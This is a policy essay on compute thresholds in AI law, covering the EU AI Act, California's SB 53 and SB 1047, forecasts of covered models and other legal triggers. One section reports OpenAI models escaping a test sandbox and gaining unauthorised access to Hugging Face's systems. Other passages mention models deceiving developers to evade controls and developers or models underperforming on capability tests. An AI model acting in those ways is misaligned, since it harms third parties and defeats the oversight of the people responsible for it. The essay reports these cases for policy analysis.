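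Epoch AI estimates that the first public model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The main threshold therefore never applied to a model that the public could use. The biological threshold would have covered far more models than it needed to. For example, the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than 20 times the limit, even though its training data left out some viral genomes.

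### How the laws count fine-tuning

Under both the European Act and SB 53, a developer that keeps training its own model must add the extra compute to the total. If someone else fine-tunes the model, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 53 treats them as a frontier developer only if their own compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

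California's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for fine-tuning. The rule applied when fine-tuning met a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing. The threshold was initially 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a state agency could have changed it from 2027.

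Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It would take on duties of its own at these levels:

| Rule | Fine-tuning compute |
|---|---|
| European guidelines | More than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing more than $10 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |

All three levels are far above the compute needed to change a model's dangerous capabilities. Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing viral knowledge in their protein models with less than a millionth of any figure in the table. The fine-tuning rules determine which company is responsible for a heavily modified model, but they don't cover changes that make an open model more dangerous using little compute. To find out whether such changes are possible, a regulator has to ask the original developer to test for them before release, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

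### Selecting models for testing

Transformer proposed using compute as a first filter. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government would restrict a model only if the tests found any. If a whole generation of models turned out to be harmless, the government could raise the threshold for the next. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal paper, adds that more capable models are likely to have unexpected dangerous abilities, which a list of known hazards would leave out.

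This is a good defence of a threshold that leads only to testing, but the laws don't quite follow that design. SB 53 does not require the state to test anything. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and public bodies checking what the companies say. Under such a law, a false alarm means some paperwork for the developer. The European duties go further by requiring developers above the threshold to reduce risks as well as look for them.

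For this design to work, someone must also be able to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend it without a new law, and the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California's legislators removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition. The state now reviews it every year, but only the legislature can change it.

Transformer acknowledged in 2024 that reasoning models might fall below a threshold based on training compute. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or adding a clause, as some versions of SB 1047 did, to cover models that perform as well as those above the threshold. It called such a clause "a bit of a fudge". Developers would also have to test a model thoroughly to find out whether the clause covered it, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

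### Misses and false alarms

Nobody can count exactly how many models the laws misclassify, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models. But the thresholds do poorly at separating the most capable models from the rest. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, released five months later and about as good on general benchmarks, is well below it, as is Kimi K2. The Commission could designate such models by decision, but it would first have to identify them in some way other than the compute threshold.

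The American threshold is higher but has the same problem. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as McCandlish disclosed in December, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report on them or to report incidents that involve them. Anthropic may do both anyway, and the law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

False alarms have attracted more attention than misses, mostly because of forecasts that the number of covered models would grow rapidly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the best known of these forecasts. It projected the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, which together implied growth of 4.6 times a year. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, and counted how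 many would pass each threshold.

| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

The counts cover only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. All versions built on one main training run count as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. A law that applies to each release separately would cover more models.

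*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. This agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's median forecast, which implies about 118 models above 10²⁶ at that date if growth is steady between 2027 and 2030. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth. But a model as capable as last year's leader could then no longer be covered by the law, while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

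Early evidence suggests that Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 was too high. Epoch AI assumed that the leading companies would keep increasing their training compute at the same pace as before. GPT-5's estimated compute and Anthropic's disclosure both suggest that they did not, although an exact comparison would require the developers' own totals. The forecasters worried that the 10²⁶ threshold would burden too many developers, but a lower count may mean that it misses capable models because their developers learned to train them with less compute.

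### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and SB 53 did not require the company to report it to the state.

Press accounts attribute the gap to the law's definition of an incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a developer must report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except during a test designed to elicit such deception. Whether a hacking test fits that exception is debatable. The state said the event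 did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had once opposed the law.

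McCandlish has given another explanation, saying that California's own review blamed the law's reliance on a compute threshold. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state presented that review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November as a step towards mandatory standards and oversight.

The two explanations are compatible, since a developer has to report an incident only if the model is above 10²⁶ FLOP and the incident is serious enough. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, so outsiders can't tell whether they were above the threshold, but the intrusion clearly wasn't serious enough under the law. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore not have made it reportable. A wider definition of an incident might have, if the models were large enough.

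SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53 but defined incidents much more broadly. They included a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of severe harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that vetoing SB 1047 was a mistake. He is probably right. Newsom's veto message objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", but the law he signed a year later kept the threshold and narrowed the definition of an incident.

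### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic now wants federal rules for large developers to start at 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in a draft bill that became public in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not include everything the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and attacks the draft as a poor starting point for negotiation.

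David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill as too broad. His post "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In it, he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he added that the threshold was about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. He argued that the rules would protect large companies from competition because they could afford to comply more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises the remarks.

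Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer expensive. If computing prices have kept falling at their earlier rate, the cost has dropped from the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 to about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. But by comparing it with 10²⁷, he treats the largest training runs as typical of the frontier. Many of Anthropic's leading models apparently used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold at that level would miss them.

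The burden on a small company would depend on the other half of the definition. If the duties fall only on large developers, a start-up that trains a $3 million model has no duties until it becomes a large developer. Sacks's word "eventually" matters because a fixed revenue or spending floor will cover more companies as the industry grows. That is a reason to adjust the floor, and it would apply equally to a threshold of 10²⁶.

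The duties are also becoming heavier, which makes false alarms more burdensome. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve AI. A low threshold is much easier to justify when crossing it leads to a published report than when it leads to a government evaluator in the office or a delayed release. Legislators could use a low threshold for reporting and make the stronger measures depend on test results, as the defenders of compute thresholds originally proposed.

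California may act first. On 7 December 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, add evaluators inside companies, revise the rules on critical safety incidents and strengthen enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that AB 1 and a stricter companion bill, SB 27, carry out the recommendations of the state's review and in places go beyond them.

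### Other legal triggers

Every alternative to compute gives up something in timing, accuracy or ease of checking.

| Trigger | When it is known | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The developer, with chip or cloud suppliers as a cross-check | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| Cost of training | Before training, as an estimate | Auditors, from market prices | Falls as computing gets cheaper |
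| Revenue | Once a year | Auditors and tax authorities | Says nothing about the model |
| Research spending | Once a year | Auditors | Depends on what counts as AI research |
| General capability index | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Developers can train for the benchmarks |
| Hazard tests | After training | Specialists with full access | A weak test makes a model look safe |

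Revenue is the easiest metric to verify. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, saying that companies with few resources should not carry the same burden as large platforms. The firm invests in such companies and would benefit. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford to comply, but a revenue threshold works only alongside a criterion that describes the model. A well-funded laboratory could train a dangerous model before it sells anything, and a large retailer could exceed the threshold with a harmless one.

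Research spending reflects what a company can build better than the compute of a single training run does, because it includes experiments and other work. A law based on spending would also cover a company that splits its work among many smaller runs. But it would have to apply to all of a company's models or use another criterion to select among them.

A trigger based on a capability index would automatically reflect improvements in method. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety once a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best score keeps rising at its recent pace, the rule would take effect in early 2029. The choice of 205 rests partly on an assumption that danger doubles with every five points, which ptd admits is heavily simplified. Epoch AI, a private research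 group, estimates all the scores together, so adding new benchmarks can change the score of a model that has not itself changed. This would be a problem for a law based on the index, because an update to the scores could change which developers it covers.

Direct tests of dangerous capabilities are the most relevant trigger for legal duties, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on them. But the tests come too late to guide security during training. If a high score brings legal duties, a developer also has a reason not to try hard to draw out the model's abilities, so outside testers would have to run the tests. Someone would still have to choose which models to test.

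For this reason most proposals combine several triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Newsom convened after his veto, judged compute the most attractive cost-based measure but said it usually worked best alongside other measures. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised, $500 million in yearly research spending or revenue, training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than 500 AI staff. It adds a separate requirement that the company's systems have frontier capabilities, and would let a commission adjust the compute figure.

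The effect of combining conditions depends on whether a model has to meet all of them or only one. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 30% | 10% |
| Both conditions required | 51% | 1% |
| Either condition enough | 9% | 19% |

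California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties only when a developer meets both a compute threshold and a revenue test. This protects small developers, but a capable model avoids those duties if either test misses it. The European Act is closer to requiring only one condition, because the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. In Congress, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act copies California's definition, including the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.
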